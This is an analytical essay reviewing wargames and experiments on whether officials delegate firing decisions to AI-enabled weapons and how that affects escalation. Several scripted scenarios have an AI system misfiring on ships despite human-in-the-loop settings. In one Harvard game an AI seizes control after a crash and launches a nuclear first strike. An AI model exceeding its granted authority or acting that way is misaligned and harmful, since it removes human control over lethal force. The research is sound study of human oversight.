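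Most of the people in DASH-3 had trained for air operations, but the organisers gave them an hour of problems that also involved ships and electronic warfare. One participant was an enlisted airman with two years' training and no experience of electronic warfare. People and software received the same 20 or so pages of briefing material, but the people often forgot or misremembered it under pressure. The company with the best tool had cleaned up every spreadsheet and translated the written guidance into a form its software could use. Colonel John Ohlund, who directs the Air Force team behind the trials, explained these caveats in Breaking Defense's *Air Force says AI tools outperform human planners in 'battle management' experiment*. So the 48 per cent does not measure how good an experienced staff's plans are on a familiar task. The trial does suggest that software can be most useful when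 tired people face unfamiliar problems, as they often do in war.

None of the tools fired weapons. Drafting courses of action is one of 13 steps towards a plan that forces can carry out, and Ohlund said that none of the six tools in DASH-3 was ready for operational use. In DASH-2 the software gave battle managers a ranked list, often with reasons, and they chose the weapon. Two minutes is very fast for planning an airstrike but too slow for a ship with 90 seconds' warning of a missile. The DASH results therefore provide little evidence on whether a crew needs automatic fire to survive.

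Faster planning could help people stay in control. A commander who gets a plan after two minutes instead of 19 has 17 more minutes to question it, provided that nobody uses the time to attack sooner or plan more attacks. But having too many options to check could use up that time. DefenseScoop's *AI tools accelerated battle management decisions during latest Air Force DASH wargame* reports that in DASH-2, two companies' tools each produced more than 6,000 solutions to about 20 problems in an hour. That left a battle manager around three minutes to choose among 300 options for each problem. If 70 per cent are valid, about 90 of the 300 are not. Nobody can check 300 options in three minutes, so a battle manager will mostly look at the top of the list. A human still makes the decision, but its quality depends heavily on how the options are ranked.

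*AI Command and Staff* (Wilcox and Metcalf, 2026) describes a game about the Pacific held at the US Army War College on 18 July 2025. One team asked Donovan, an AI system from the company Scale AI, for a plan. The plan looked sound but did not account for limits on resources. The team realised this half an hour into play, but one member still defended the plan: "The machine said it was okay." The team was slow to change the plan and nearly lost the game as a result. In an exercise on 1 July, however, students responding to a Chinese cyberattack proposed a policy far less aggressive than the AI's first recommendation. Wilcox and Metcalf call this evidence anecdotal. Donovan was running GPT-4o, a model from 2024. A newer model might well have accounted for the resource limits, but people would not necessarily defer to it less.

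### Letting software defend a network

Cyber defence is where officers have come closest to asking for delegation after a game. On 27 April 2026, the US Army brought 14 senior executives from technology companies to the Pentagon for a half-day exercise. In the scenario, a crisis in the Indo-Pacific has turned into a cyber war, and the adversary's AI repeatedly attacks Army networks, adapting faster than human defenders can respond.

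Brandon Pugh, the Army's principal cyber adviser, asked afterwards whether the degree of human involvement should depend on the situation, with more risk accepted in a conflict than in peacetime. Lieutenant General Christopher Eubank, the head of Army Cyber Command, told his staff to work out a "risk acceptance continuum" for when AI agents may act against an intrusion by themselves instead of only reporting it, according to Breaking Defense's *Army plans fast follow-up to AI cyber wargame with industry*. Robert Work had already named cyber warfare as a case for delegating to machines in 2016.

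The exercise gives little independent support for it, however. The organisers had written into the scenario that people were too slow, and participants discussed what to do about that. It was a seminar in which each executive made suggestions and officers asked questions. Nobody simulated the attacks step by step. The participants listed in the U.S. Army's *Army convenes industry leaders for AI tabletop exercise focused on cyber defense* (2026) came from firms such as Google, Microsoft, OpenAI and CrowdStrike, which sell AI or security software. The Army intends to test some of the tools within 30 to 90 days.

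Letting software respond to a network intruder is also different from letting a weapon fire. If an agent wrongly disconnects a computer, a technician can usually reconnect it, although in wartime people could die because of the interruption. Officers' acceptance of automatic responses on their own networks therefore does not show that they would accept automatic missile fire near a foreign navy.

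### Players who kept a person in the loop

Players in another game did have to make that choice about ships, and they refused to delegate. In autumn 2025 Stanford's Hoover Institution ran a crisis game in Washington with political staffers and China specialists. They played senior members of China's Central Military Commission, which commands the country's armed forces, and advised President Xi Jinping. In the scenario, American and Chinese forces were crowding the waters around Taiwan, and a Chinese militia vessel had already fired on an American helicopter. A naval commander asked permission to turn on an AI system that could coordinate the defences of every Chinese ship in the region and respond to an attack faster than any human. The system had reached 95 per cent accuracy in tests but had never been used in combat.

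Keating, who took part, reports that every group turned the system on only with a human in the loop and kept to this however dangerous the crisis became. The players knew about the system's speed advantage and had been told it was reliable. Because every group considered the same fast system, we cannot tell from the game whether a slower one would have made them even more cautious. But the game is a clear counterexample to the idea that danger and speed will push any sensible commander to delegate.

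The system then malfunctioned and opened fire on an American ship anyway, killing several people. American politicians called for revenge, and the United States moved towards an alliance with Taiwan. The organisers had scripted the misfire, as in the *Human vs. Machine* game, where it happens whatever the players recommend. The game can therefore show how people respond to such an accident, but not that keeping a person in the loop fails to prevent one. Rebecca Hersman, a former Pentagon official, told Keating that human control means, at a minimum, that a system will not exceed the authority it has been given, a condition that the scripted malfunction removes.

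A game's script can also produce a first strike. In Red Horizon, a Harvard crisis exercise that the Davis Center describes, a software crash puts an AI in charge of the American side, and the AI tries to win by launching a devastating nuclear first strike. The scenario gives players a useful emergency to practise on, but no player chose the attack.

### An attack on a timid opponent

One game with human players since 2024 ended with an attack that the AI may have encouraged. In the National Security Institute's *Artificial Instinct* (2024), a team playing China faced two versions of the American National Security Council (the president's main advisers on foreign and military policy), one made up of people and one run by AI. The team backed down against the people, but against the AI it decided to attack Kinmen and Matsu, islands that Taiwan governs close to the Chinese coast, in preparation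 for an invasion.

The National Security Institute suggests that the human council signalled more willingness to act aggressively, while the AI signalled a preference for minimising confrontation. If this is right, the Chinese players attacked because the AI looked timid. The usual worry is almost the opposite, that a government will strike because it fears a fast and deadly opponent. In Schelling's terms, the players had lowered their estimate of c1, the loss from attacking a rival who would have stayed peaceful. The AI was an adviser and policymaker, not an AI-enabled weapon. It left some questions unanswered, and a different model or set of instructions could have produced a tougher opponent. Still, the game suggests that a government could invite an attack by letting its rival believe that a cautious machine is making its decisions.

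### Promising to shoot second

Other organisers have used games to look for ways to prevent these incidents. CNAS and the Hoover Institution brought together officials, officers and AI experts to test confidence-building measures, which are agreements or public promises that make military behaviour more predictable. The game is set in 2030, when China is holding live-fire exercises in the South China Sea and the United States sends forces to support the Philippines. Both sides have large numbers of uncrewed aircraft and vessels. The organisers divided participants into groups and asked them how the crisis might unfold with different measures in place.

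The experts concluded that the United States and its allies should adopt safety rules for uncrewed systems even if China rejects or later breaks them. Tom Shugart, the retired submarine commander who convened the game, told Breaking Defense (*Avoiding accidental armageddon*) that the United States would probably concede little, since it would likely program its vehicles to follow such rules anyway. Predictable American vehicles would also remove one source of confusion. CNAS (2024) considers verifiable measures that build on existing safety rules for ships and aircraft the most promising, but acknowledges that successful measures of this kind have been rare.

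Under one proposal from the same workshop, a government could declare that its armed autonomous systems will "shoot second", meaning that they will return fire but never fire first. This resembles Schelling's advice that a government can make itself safer by visibly reducing its ability to surprise a rival. But the reduction would be hard to demonstrate, because the rival cannot inspect the software. A system could also break the rule by accident if it mistook a flare or a collision for an attack. Founders Pledge, whose grant helped to pay for the project, describes the exercise as a stress test of the proposals. The exercise is more useful for finding such gaps than for estimating how many incidents the rules would prevent.

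### What a single game can establish

When organisers play a game only once or twice, much of its value lies in how and why the players decided as they did, as War on the Rocks argues. The RAND game is good evidence that a blockade nobody understands can lead to attacks on machines, then to the death of a crew, and then to a missile attack. After the game, it is harder to say with confidence that a war between robots would stay between robots. A navy could use the sequence to decide in advance how it would respond to the loss of an unmanned ship.

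We cannot estimate from one game how likely this path is. A missile attack would be expected if such crises led to one in nine games out of ten, but it would not be very surprising if the true figure were three in ten. We also cannot conclude that AI caused the outcome. China began the game by announcing that it would impose its will on its neighbours, which might have led to the same fight with crewed ships and human staff. If RAND had run the crisis ten times with AI and ten times without it, and missile attacks had occurred in six games with AI and five without, most of the danger would have come from the scenario.

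Even a comparison is not enough if each version is run only once. The National Security Institute compared an AI council with a human one, but the result may have depended on who sat on the human council. If its members had been more timid, the Chinese team might have attacked them too.

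## The Stanford experiment with an AI ship-defence system

Researchers at Stanford ran the same crisis with 48 teams, enough to compare groups. In *Human vs. Machine*, Max Lamparth, Jacquelyn Schneider and colleagues asked the teams, made up of 214 experts, whether an American fleet near Taiwan should let an AI system fire its defensive weapons. This is probably the most direct test so far of whether people delegate more to a more accurate weapon. In the first move, the researchers varied the system's stated accuracy and the crew's training, but neither had a detectable effect on the teams' advice.

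The players had backgrounds in the armed forces, intelligence, government and universities. An archive record by Schneider, Lamparth and Trinkunas, *AI GONE AWRY Game, 2023-2024*, describes what appears to be the same game and dates it from 8 August 2023 to 19 November 2024. The archive's title reveals that the AI goes wrong, but the players' slides were neutrally headed "U.S.-PRC Crisis Simulation".

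### A fleet among fishing boats

The crisis builds over three months. In April 2026 an unusually large group of Chinese bombers enters the zone where Taiwan monitors approaching aircraft. In May the United States promises Taiwan advanced missiles and artillery, which will require up to 1,000 American advisers and trainers on the island. China responds in June with exercises that look like a rehearsal for an invasion, and the United States sends a carrier strike group (an aircraft carrier and its escorts) towards the Taiwan Strait.

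Chinese coastguard ships order the Americans to leave. Boats crewed by the maritime militia, fishermen who work alongside China's armed forces, come close enough to risk collisions. Chinese fighters fly over the fleet and lock their missile systems on to American ships and aircraft. When a damaged destroyer tries to return to port, the militia boats crowd it more aggressively. The Americans send security personnel to the destroyer by helicopter. The militia fire at the helicopter with light weapons but hit nobody, and the American commander decides not to return fire.

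The players play six officials who advise the president: the deputy national security adviser, the deputy secretaries of defence and state, the deputy director of national intelligence, the vice chairman of the Joint Chiefs of Staff, and the commander of American forces in the Indo-Pacific. They plan for the next seven days, according to their slides, the Hoover Institution's *U.S.-PRC Crisis Simulation* (2023). The president's priorities are, in order, to protect the lives of American service members, limit damage to the fleet and avoid escalating the crisis.

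The fleet's commander has asked for permission to turn on a new system that links the defences of every ship in the group. It uses AI to tell friend from foe, rank targets and decide how best to engage them. The system has passed all its tests, but nobody has used it in a crisis. It can work with a human in the loop or fully autonomously. The organisers also tell the players that the crews are overworked and that the existing defences cannot respond quickly enough to so many boats and aircraft.

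Full autonomy improves the system's "combat effectiveness" by 25 to 30 per cent because it can engage targets faster. The slides don't define the term. If it means the number of attackers the fleet can stop, a fleet that can stop 20 with a human in the loop could stop 25 or 26 with automatic fire. The fleet would need automatic fire to stop the whole attack only if there were 21 to 26 attackers. This gain is small compared with the fivefold gain from faster approval in the earlier missile example.

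### Seven orders to choose from

Each team described the outcome it wanted from the crisis and then picked from seven orders. It could pick more than one.

| Order | When the ships may fire | Who makes the engagement decision |
|---|---|---|
| Fire at Chinese vessels close to the fleet with any weapon the commander thinks appropriate | Immediately | The commander |
| Hold fire unless fired upon | After an attack | Not specified |
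| Hold fire without the president's approval | After the president approves | The president |
| Put the automated defences on automatic fire | Not specified | The AI, which also picks the target |
| Put the automated defences under manual firing control | Not specified | A person, after the AI picks the target |
| Leave both decisions to people | Not specified | A person, who also picks the target |
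| Hold fire at all costs | Never | Nobody |

Teams had a reason to pick several orders, because some restrict when ships may fire and others determine who decides. For example, a team could combine automatic fire with an order to hold fire unless fired upon, so that the AI would make the engagement decision but the fleet could not attack first. Another team could order an immediate attack on the boats and require people to choose every target, which would be far more aggressive even though it would involve no delegation.

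Only automatic fire counts as delegation in the sense used here. The order does not specify whether an officer watches the system and can stop it, so the answers do not distinguish teams that wanted a human on the loop from teams that wanted no supervision.

The order to fire at nearby vessels is the closest option on the list to a first strike. But the militia has already shot at an American helicopter, so a team could reasonably describe its attack as retaliation. It might also want to clear a path for the damaged destroyer, or fear that the boats are about to attack the carrier. Researchers would need the team's written account of its aims to tell these motives apart.

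The researchers also calculated an aggressiveness score by subtracting the number of de-escalatory orders from the number of aggressive ones and adjusting for the total. They classified the three orders to hold fire as de-escalatory and the other four as aggressive. Because automatic fire adds as much to the score as leaving every decision to people, the score is of little use for measuring delegation. The researchers acknowledge that the classification is subjective, and they use the score mainly to compare people with language models that played the same game.

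### What 97 per cent accuracy means among 200 boats

Half of the versions described a system that had correctly assessed threats 70 to 85 per cent of the time in testing, and the other half gave a figure of 95 to 99 per cent. This difference is very large when most of the boats are harmless.

Suppose 200 boats approach the fleet and four of them intend to attack. A system that misjudges 20 per cent of both hostile and harmless boats will flag about 39 of the 196 harmless ones as hostile, while a system that misjudges 3 per cent will flag about six. The table gives averages for the whole range of figures in the experiment.

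| Accuracy | Harmless boats flagged | Hostile boats missed | Share of alarms that are real |
|---|---|---|---|
| 70% | 59 | 1.2 | 5% |
| 80% | 39 | 0.8 | 8% |
| 85% | 29 | 0.6 | 10% |
| 95% | 10 | 0.2 | 28% |
| 97% | 6 | 0.1 | 40% |
| 99% | 2 | 0.04 | 67% |

With automatic fire, the 80 per cent system could attack 39 fishing boats to stop three real attackers. A human in the loop would reduce the damage, but the system's accuracy would still matter. If officers caught nine out of ten false alarms, the fleet would fire on about four harmless boats with the 80 per cent system and on fewer than one, on average, with the 97 per cent system. If tired officers caught only half, it would fire on about 20 and three harmless boats, respectively.

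A team that worked through the numbers had a strong reason to reject automatic fire with the less accurate system. It still had a decent reason with the better one, because most alarms are false even at 97 per cent accuracy. A team that cared about escalation could therefore take the figures into account and give the same advice at both levels.

A single accuracy figure also doesn't show which mistakes the system makes. A program that labelled every boat harmless would be right about 196 of the 200, or 98 per cent, but would miss all four attackers. Another program might catch all four, wrongly flag four fishing boats, and also be 98 per cent accurate. The second program is better because the president's first priority is to protect American lives, but the players could not tell from the figure alone which one they had.

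It is also unclear what would count as a correct assessment in this crisis. The militia boats are not friendly, and they are deliberately creating a danger of collision, but most of them are probably not about to attack. Software can learn to recognise a type of boat from pictures and radar tracks, but working out what the crew intends is much harder, and a boat that has only harassed the fleet all morning could attack in the afternoon.

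### No effect, but on how many teams?

As its main result for human players, *Human vs. Machine* reports an effect of China's behaviour in the second half of the game but no effect of the weapon's accuracy or the crew's training.

An earlier version of *Human vs. Machine*, based on 107 of the experts in 21 teams, found "a tendency of an effect" for accuracy, but it was too weak to be statistically significant. The later version, with 48 teams, reports no effect. If accuracy had a large influence on the advice, the extra teams should have made it clearer. A moderate influence is still possible, because 48 teams is a small number for this kind of comparison.

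A bigger problem is that "no effect" could describe two very different groups of experts. Suppose 24 teams got the accurate system and 24 got the inaccurate one. If two teams in each group chose automatic fire, experts would be reluctant to delegate even to a very accurate weapon, which would be fairly reassuring. If 18 teams in each group chose it, experts would delegate readily even to a weapon that could misjudge three boats in ten, which would be alarming. The measured effect of accuracy would be zero in both cases.

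*Human vs. Machine* does not report how many human teams chose each order. Its charts show how much more or less often language models chose each order than people did. People chose automatic fire less often than GPT-3.5, which OpenAI released in 2022, but this does not show whether many or few of them did. A count of the orders would tell us more about delegation than the test of accuracy does. The researchers have put their data and code online, except for information that would violate the players' privacy.

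The null result for training is also hard to interpret because the two versions differed in both crew training and system testing. In the low-training version, the organisers said that the system had gone through basic safety checks in simulations, that the whole crew had received computer-based training, and that some had practised with the system itself. In the high-training version, they described a well-trained crew and a system that had also been tested in stressful conditions much like the current crisis. A skilled crew can supervise the system better, which is a reason to keep a human in the loop, but a system that has worked under stress needs less supervision and so could be left to fire by itself. These effects could cancel out, so the null result does not mean that neither mattered.

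Players may also have distrusted the accuracy figures. Tests may not include hundreds of fishing boats that behave dangerously without attacking, and every team knew that nobody had used the system in a crisis. A player who heard "95 to 99 per cent" might have expected closer to 80. If distrust explains the result, accuracy should have mattered more in the versions with realistic testing. But with 48 teams split across four combinations of accuracy and training, each combination would have had only about 12 teams, which may be too few to show such a difference.

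### The shooting that every team had to face

The second move begins after three days and hundreds of incidents. An American destroyer linked to the AI system opens fire on militia boats near the fleet and causes significant Chinese casualties. People in China treat the dead fishermen as heroes and call on their government to punish the United States. America's allies wait silently to see what Washington will do.

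The accident is written into the script, so it is not a finding of the experiment. In the script, the president has put the system on automatic fire whatever the team advised, so even a team that ordered the fleet to hold fire at all costs must deal with the deaths.

The script is plausible, though. Suppose the fleet has 300 encounters with harmless boats, and a 99 per cent accurate system wrongly fires in 1 per cent of them, independently each time. The chance of at least one wrongful shot is 1 minus 0.99 to the power of 300, or about 95 per cent. If an officer stopped nine out of ten of these shots, the chance would fall to about 26 per cent. With a 97 per cent accurate system and the same officer, it would be about 59 per cent. These figures are not forecasts, because real errors tend to cluster and a sensible system would not fire every time it flagged a boat. But they show that a long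 standoff creates many opportunities for a mistake, even with a good system and a person approving each shot.

The organisers then randomly gave teams one of two descriptions of China. In the first, American intelligence reports that Xi Jinping said in a secret speech that the time is ripe to reunite the motherland. China declares the seas around Taiwan to be its internal waters and starts regulating all flights to and from the island. In the second, China condemns the shooting but calls for calm. It plans live-fire military exercises, but American intelligence sees no new deployments, and the militia and coastguard boats have moved away from the fleet.

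The teams' responses depended on which version of China they faced. This suggests that players read their briefings and that the game could detect a strong effect. It also fits Schelling's argument that the decision to attack depends heavily on what leaders think the rival is about to do. An accidental shooting is more dangerous when the rival already seems to want war.

But the experiment does not show that people care about a rival's intentions and not about the accuracy of their own weapons. The organisers described China's intentions through a leader's speech, new territorial claims and reports of what its forces were doing, but described accuracy in one sentence with a percentage. The teams also chose from different lists at the two stages. A fairer comparison would make accuracy just as vivid, for instance by telling some teams that the system had fired on a ferry during its last exercise.

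*Human vs. Machine* also looked at whether teams behaved consistently. The probability of acting aggressively in the second move was 94 per cent (uncertainty range 86 to 100) for teams that had acted aggressively in the first, and 65 per cent (50 to 78) for teams that had de-escalated. The people on a team may therefore have influenced its advice more than the weapon's description did. However, the experiment did not randomly assign teams to be aggressive, and of the 14 options in the second move, only diplomacy and economic incentives count as de-escalatory. Even gathering foreign intelligence and defending the fleet count as aggressive.

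### The same crisis from the Chinese side

In the Hoover Institution session that Keating describes in *How AI could make wars go nuclear*, every group kept a human in the loop. This helps to fill the gap in the published results, though the players were different. If most of the 48 earlier teams also kept a human in the loop, accuracy had no effect because experts would not delegate at either level of accuracy.

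The players had all heard the same accuracy figure, so the session could not test whether a more accurate system would have changed their minds. Keating does not say how many groups took part. He agreed not to name or quote the other players, so readers have only his account of what they decided and very little about their reasons.

The players were also Americans playing Chinese generals. When the National Security Institute used American staff to play China in its own version of the crisis, it warned of "mirror imaging", the mistake of assuming a rival thinks as you do. Political staffers in Washington may be more familiar with the idea of keeping a human in the loop than with how China's Central Military Commission would weigh the risks. So the session is better evidence of how Americans interested in foreign policy think about AI weapons than of what Beijing would do.

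Players can also choose "human in the loop" without settling who would approve each shot, which would make a large difference in a battle. Keating's group liked the system because it could save "precious seconds" when ships were under attack, yet he writes that the setting they chose "would require us to give a final order before firing". If he means this literally, some of the most senior officers in China would have to approve shots for ships hundreds of miles away, and an incoming missile would arrive before they had finished discussing it. More likely, the group expected officers aboard the ships to approve each shot.

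The accident also has a different cause in each version. In the published experiment, the president sets the system to fire automatically, so the players can blame the deaths on a decision to delegate. In Keating's session, the players have required a person's approval, but the system malfunctions anyway. Players might want tighter human control after the first game and want to turn the system off after the second, so their responses to the shooting are hard to compare even though the story is nearly the same.

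Schneider told Keating that she has run games on AI and crisis escalation for several years, with players taking the roles of countries on both sides. Chinese and American sessions that used the same range of accuracy figures could show whether people delegate more when they imagine themselves in a more centralised government. Keating's session cannot show this because it has no American group for comparison.

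### A defensive weapon with a small advantage

The experiment is a good test of the claim that greater accuracy leads commanders to delegate, but it provides much less evidence about the other three claims about AI-enabled weapons.

All 48 Stanford teams had the AI system, so the experiment had no comparison group. The National Security Institute ran its adapted version without an AI weapon on the list of options, and its human team allowed only the limited force needed to reach and help the stranded destroyer, with non-lethal methods first where possible. But that was a single team with a different set of choices, so it cannot serve as the missing comparison group.

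The weapon is also the wrong kind for testing whether AI pushes states to strike first, because it protects ships from attack and cannot destroy missiles in China before they launch. Under Schelling's formula, a more accurate defence should not make players attack, and might make them more patient. An experiment in which greater accuracy did not make players attack therefore does not contradict analysts who worry about AI that can find and destroy a rival's missile launchers.

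The opponent also gives the players no reason to fear that they must use their forces now or lose them. Militia boats can hurt American sailors, but they cannot wipe out the American forces in the Pacific in a surprise attack. To create that fear, the organisers could replace the boats with missile batteries that might destroy the carrier in the first ten minutes of a war.

The experiment also did not vary speed. Every team heard that automatic fire would improve effectiveness by 25 to 30 per cent. A team might turn down that advantage but accept automatic fire if it let the fleet stop five times as many missiles. The scenario puts some pressure on players because overworked crews are falling behind. But keeping a human in the loop may solve much of that problem, since the AI still finds and ranks the targets. Teams could get most of the system's benefit without giving up the engagement decision.

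The players had time to talk, they were planning for a whole week, and nobody would die if they were wrong. A captain who sees ten missiles on the radar might switch to automatic fire at once, whatever a committee in Washington recommended, so the experiment can tell us only a limited amount about behaviour in combat. This matters less for studying rules of engagement, because officials often write those in meeting rooms before any shooting starts, and a captain would have to break an order to use automatic fire if the rules forbade it.

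The meetings were probably calmer than real ones, though. In its slides for players, the Hoover Institution asked them to cooperate and told them the game was not about internal politics or rivalry between the armed services. In a real crisis, the regional commander might argue fiercely for the freedom to protect the fleet, while the State Department might want every weapon under tight control. A commander who lost the argument could also go to the secretary of defence or the press. A polite discussion among experts leaves out some of the pressure that could lead a government to delegate.

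These problems are fairly easy to fix, because the Hoover Institution's *Wargaming and Crisis Simulation Initiative* keeps its game materials in an open archive for others to reuse and modify. Researchers could add a comparison group with ordinary ship defences. They could also tell some teams that automatic fire stops 25 per cent more missiles and others that it stops 400 per cent more. If the teams given the higher figure still kept a human in the loop, that would be much stronger evidence that officials will not give up control for speed.

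## Experiments on uncertainty about a rival's technology

The Stanford experiment varied the stated accuracy of the players' own weapon, which had no detectable effect. In a real crisis, leaders must also guess what a rival's software can do, because satellite photographs can show how many ships it has but not how good its algorithms are. In early 2023 CSIS ran two tabletop exercises to test whether this uncertainty makes people more aggressive. The 29 players each had at least ten years' experience in national security.

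### A rival with an unknown amount of AI

The players lead Green State, an invented country whose ally, Orange State, has a maritime dispute with Purple State. Green and Purple both have nuclear weapons and could retaliate after a nuclear attack. Green wants to stop Purple from attacking Orange without starting a wider war. Purple's moves follow a script that the players don't know about, and the crisis gets worse whatever the players do.

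CSIS randomly split the players into two groups, which met in separate rooms. Both received the same description of the crisis, the armed forces and Green's aims. One group's intelligence estimate described Purple's AI and rated it roughly equal to Green's. The other group knew that Purple used AI but not how far its commanders relied on it.

| Round | What Purple does | What each player decides |
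|---|---|---|
| 1 | Enters a crisis with Orange, but does not attack | Three options from a list of 24 (diplomatic, informational, military and economic), each graded from 1 to 6 for severity |
| 2 | Fires about 40 cruise missiles at an airfield and a naval base in Orange, killing four Green advisers and perhaps 20 of Orange's personnel | A military response, which part of Purple's military network to hit, and how likely the response is to lead to nuclear escalation |
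| 3 | Attacks across Orange, hits Green's satellites, warning radars, bomber bases and submarine ports, and threatens to use nuclear weapons | A new military response and a new estimate of the nuclear risk |

In the first round, the two groups chose similar mixes of options, and CSIS found no significant difference in how severe the options were. No player relied on military options alone. Players in both groups looked for a diplomatic way out and wanted more surveillance of Purple's forces. Those who did not know about Purple's AI put more effort into diplomacy, partly to find out what they were dealing with.

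The two groups may have played differently in ways the averages don't show. Players who knew about Purple's AI chose the mildest kind of option ten times, compared with four times for players who did not know. Those who did not know chose options of severity 3 more often, 23 times (60 per cent of their choices) compared with 14 (36 per cent). CSIS thinks that players who knew about the AI expected it to notice a faint signal, while the others were probing to see how Purple would react. But the percentages imply that each group made only about 39 choices, and every player made three, so a few people could account for the difference.

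Some players worried that Purple's automated warning systems would mistake extra surveillance for preparation for an attack. CSIS replies that wars are rare, so software trained on past events would usually predict something more ordinary. Suppose one surge in surveillance out of 10,000 comes before an attack, and the software detects a pattern that is 100 times more likely before an attack than at other times. The chance of an attack is still only about 1 per cent. That is reassuring if the software reports the probability, but less so if it only sounds an alarm, because a government that fears a surprise attack may have set the alarm to go off at very low probabilities, as Schelling's argument about warning systems implies.

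After Purple attacked, players could aim at its sensors, its communications, its data centres, the systems that help its leaders decide, or its weapons. CSIS again found no significant difference between the groups. In discussion, players who knew about Purple's AI talked about confusing the software that advised its leaders, to slow the crisis. They were wary of hitting data centres, which often share power and telecommunications with civilians. Players who did not know about the AI leaned towards destroying weapons, which would weaken Purple however good its software was. Some also feared that cutting Purple's communications would leave its AI giving advice based on old data.

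The groups also gave similar estimates of the nuclear risk. In the second round, they mostly expected Purple to respond with limited conventional attacks. In the third round, they saw a greater danger of conventional strikes on Green's nuclear forces.

### Heavier strikes after the war had started

Only one of at least six comparisons showed a significant difference, which was in the military response in the third round. Players who knew about Purple's AI chose limited strikes that left Purple a way to back down, while players who didn't know chose heavier conventional strikes. The players who didn't know argued that a hard blow would end the fighting, and they wanted it to make up for what they didn't know about Purple's software.

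This result does not show that uncertainty about AI leads to first strikes, because by the third round Purple had already attacked twice, killed Green personnel and was threatening to use nuclear weapons. Only the first round could show whether players would attack before their rival did, and there the unknown AI made no significant difference. The heavier strikes might have caused inadvertent escalation if Purple had answered a strike meant to end the war with a larger one, but Purple's moves were scripted, so the game could not test this.

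The experiment also did not vary how much AI Purple had. Both groups faced a rival with AI, but one group received a more informative intelligence estimate, which also told players that the two sides were about equal. The heavier strikes by players with the vaguer estimate could therefore reflect either uncertainty or a fear that Purple was far ahead. CSIS acknowledges that future games need some groups that face no AI and others that face more of it. Without them, its statement that AI "does not pose risks on its own" goes further than its evidence.

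The first round also gave players little reason to fear a disarming attack. Both countries could retaliate after a nuclear strike, so in Schelling's terms c3 was probably close to c2 and the threshold for striking first was high. An unknown AI that might be able to track Green's submarines would have been a harder test.

The experiment did not measure delegation. Players chose responses and targets, but nobody asked them to write rules of engagement or to decide whether Green's own weapons could fire without approval. CSIS's view that no senior leader is likely to hand every decision to an algorithm in a crisis may well be true, but the game did not test it.

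### A weapon against nuclear command

In *Hacking Nuclear Stability*, Schneider, Schechter and Shaffer (2023) ran a much larger experiment to test whether leaders who fear losing control of their nuclear weapons will use them early. They put 580 players in 115 teams through the same crisis, giving some a technological advantage over a nuclear rival and others a weakness. They used hacking as their example of a new technology.

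Each team of four to six people plays the cabinet of Our State, with roles such as head of state and minister of defence. Other State, an equally strong neighbour with its own nuclear weapons, has stirred up a revolt in Gray Region, a part of Our State, and announced that it now rules there. In the second scenario, Other State has invaded, readied its nuclear forces and is considering using them preemptively. For each scenario, the team writes a plan and chooses from 16 types of action, and its members then fill in surveys about their reasons. Nobody plays Other State, and the organisers do not work out what each plan would achieve.

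The organisers also gave each team two slides about nuclear command and control, meaning the people, computers and communications through which a government orders a launch. Each team learned from one slide whether it could hack into Other State's system, and from the other whether Other State could hack into the team's. A hack would very probably work, and would stop the victim from launching nuclear weapons for an unknown length of time. The organisers varied both facts at random, which made four groups.

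| Team's position | Put nuclear forces on alert in the first scenario | Used nuclear weapons in the second scenario |
|---|---|---|
| Could hack the rival and was safe from hacking | 41% | 21% |
| Could hack the rival but was vulnerable itself | 38% | 11% |
| Was vulnerable and could not hack the rival | 28% | 0% |
| Neither | 28% | 0% |

No team in the third row used nuclear weapons, though these teams should have been the quickest to launch if fear of losing control led to early nuclear use. Across all groups, no team used nuclear weapons in the first scenario, and only 9 per cent did in the second.

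The numbers are small, but luck is unlikely to explain the pattern of nuclear use. If the groups were about the same size, around nine teams used nuclear weapons. If the ability to hack made no difference, the chance that all nine would fall in the half of teams that had it is about one in 500. The gap in alerts, roughly 23 teams against 16, could easily be chance. In the second scenario, almost 90 per cent of the teams that could hack went on alert, and the teams with only a weakness were the least likely to.

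Among players with only a weakness, 60 per cent in the first scenario and 48 per cent in the second reported that it had held them back from using nuclear weapons. Some doubted that their weapons would work, so their restraint was not always a sign of calm. Others did not want to be the first to use them. On one team, a player wrote of being "overruled and impeached as head of executive for pushing to use nuclear arsenal".

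Schelling's formula shows how a weakness can restrain a leader. A vulnerable leader loses more by waiting, which raises c3. But if the order to launch may never get through, an attack is also likely to go badly, which raises c1 and c2. With c1, c2 and c3 at their earlier values of 20, 60 and 80, the threshold for striking was 0.5. If the weakness raises them to 40, 120 and 140, the threshold rises to about 0.67. An advantage, such as being able to hack the rival, can lower the threshold. If it reduces c1 to 10 and c2 to 30 while c3 stays at 80, the threshold drops to about 0.17.

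Teams with the advantage did become bolder. In the first scenario, 45 per cent of the teams that had the cyber weapon and were safe from hacking used it, compared with about half that share of the teams that had it but were also vulnerable. When the crisis got worse, the figures rose to 82 and 92 per cent respectively. The most common reason for using the weapon was to limit Other State's ability to launch a nuclear attack. Strategists call attacks with this aim "counterforce", and 43 teams described a counterforce campaign in their plans for the second scenario. Twenty relied on hacking alone, and 19 combined it with other attacks on the nuclear forces, such as air strikes. The remaining four, which did not have the cyber weapon, planned attacks without hacking.

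Players seem to have trusted their own hack more than they feared the enemy's, even though the two slides had nearly the same wording about uncertainty. Many vulnerable teams planned to patch the weakness although, according to their slide, it was unclear how to do so. Just over 30 per cent of the teams that had no cyber weapon still included one in their plans for the second scenario.

None of this was a first strike in the strict sense, because Other State had already seized territory. But attacking a country's nuclear forces during a conventional war can give that country a reason to launch the nuclear weapons it has left. Schneider and colleagues therefore see the main danger as inadvertent escalation by a government that is too confident in its technology.

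Players came from many backgrounds, which makes the result more general than one from a single group of American officials. The researchers ran the game in places such as Norway, Argentina and Thailand, and 29 per cent of the players were not American. In The Record's interview *Wargames director Jackie Schneider on why cyber is one of 'the most ...'*, Schneider said that cyber experts and nuclear experts handled the crises very similarly and differed mostly in the details. Players also appear to have understood the scenario. When the researchers compared an online version of the game with an identical survey, 97.5 per cent of players answered questions about the scenario correctly, against 73 per cent of survey respondents.

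### Giving up control to keep a deterrent

The vulnerable teams did not rush to launch, but many looked for ways to preserve their ability to do so. These included predelegation, which gives lower-ranking commanders authority in advance to use nuclear weapons, and automating the launch. Schneider and colleagues quote one team that planned to "emphasize dead hand orders", a reference to the Soviet system for launching a nuclear attack automatically.

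Automatic launch delegates the firing decision to a machine, while predelegation leaves it with a person, although a much less senior one. Both remove the head of government from the decision and make an accident more likely. For example, one team told its commanders to retaliate after a nuclear attack or a successful attack on the command system. Under that order, a commander who lost contact because of a power failure might conclude that a hack had succeeded, and launch.

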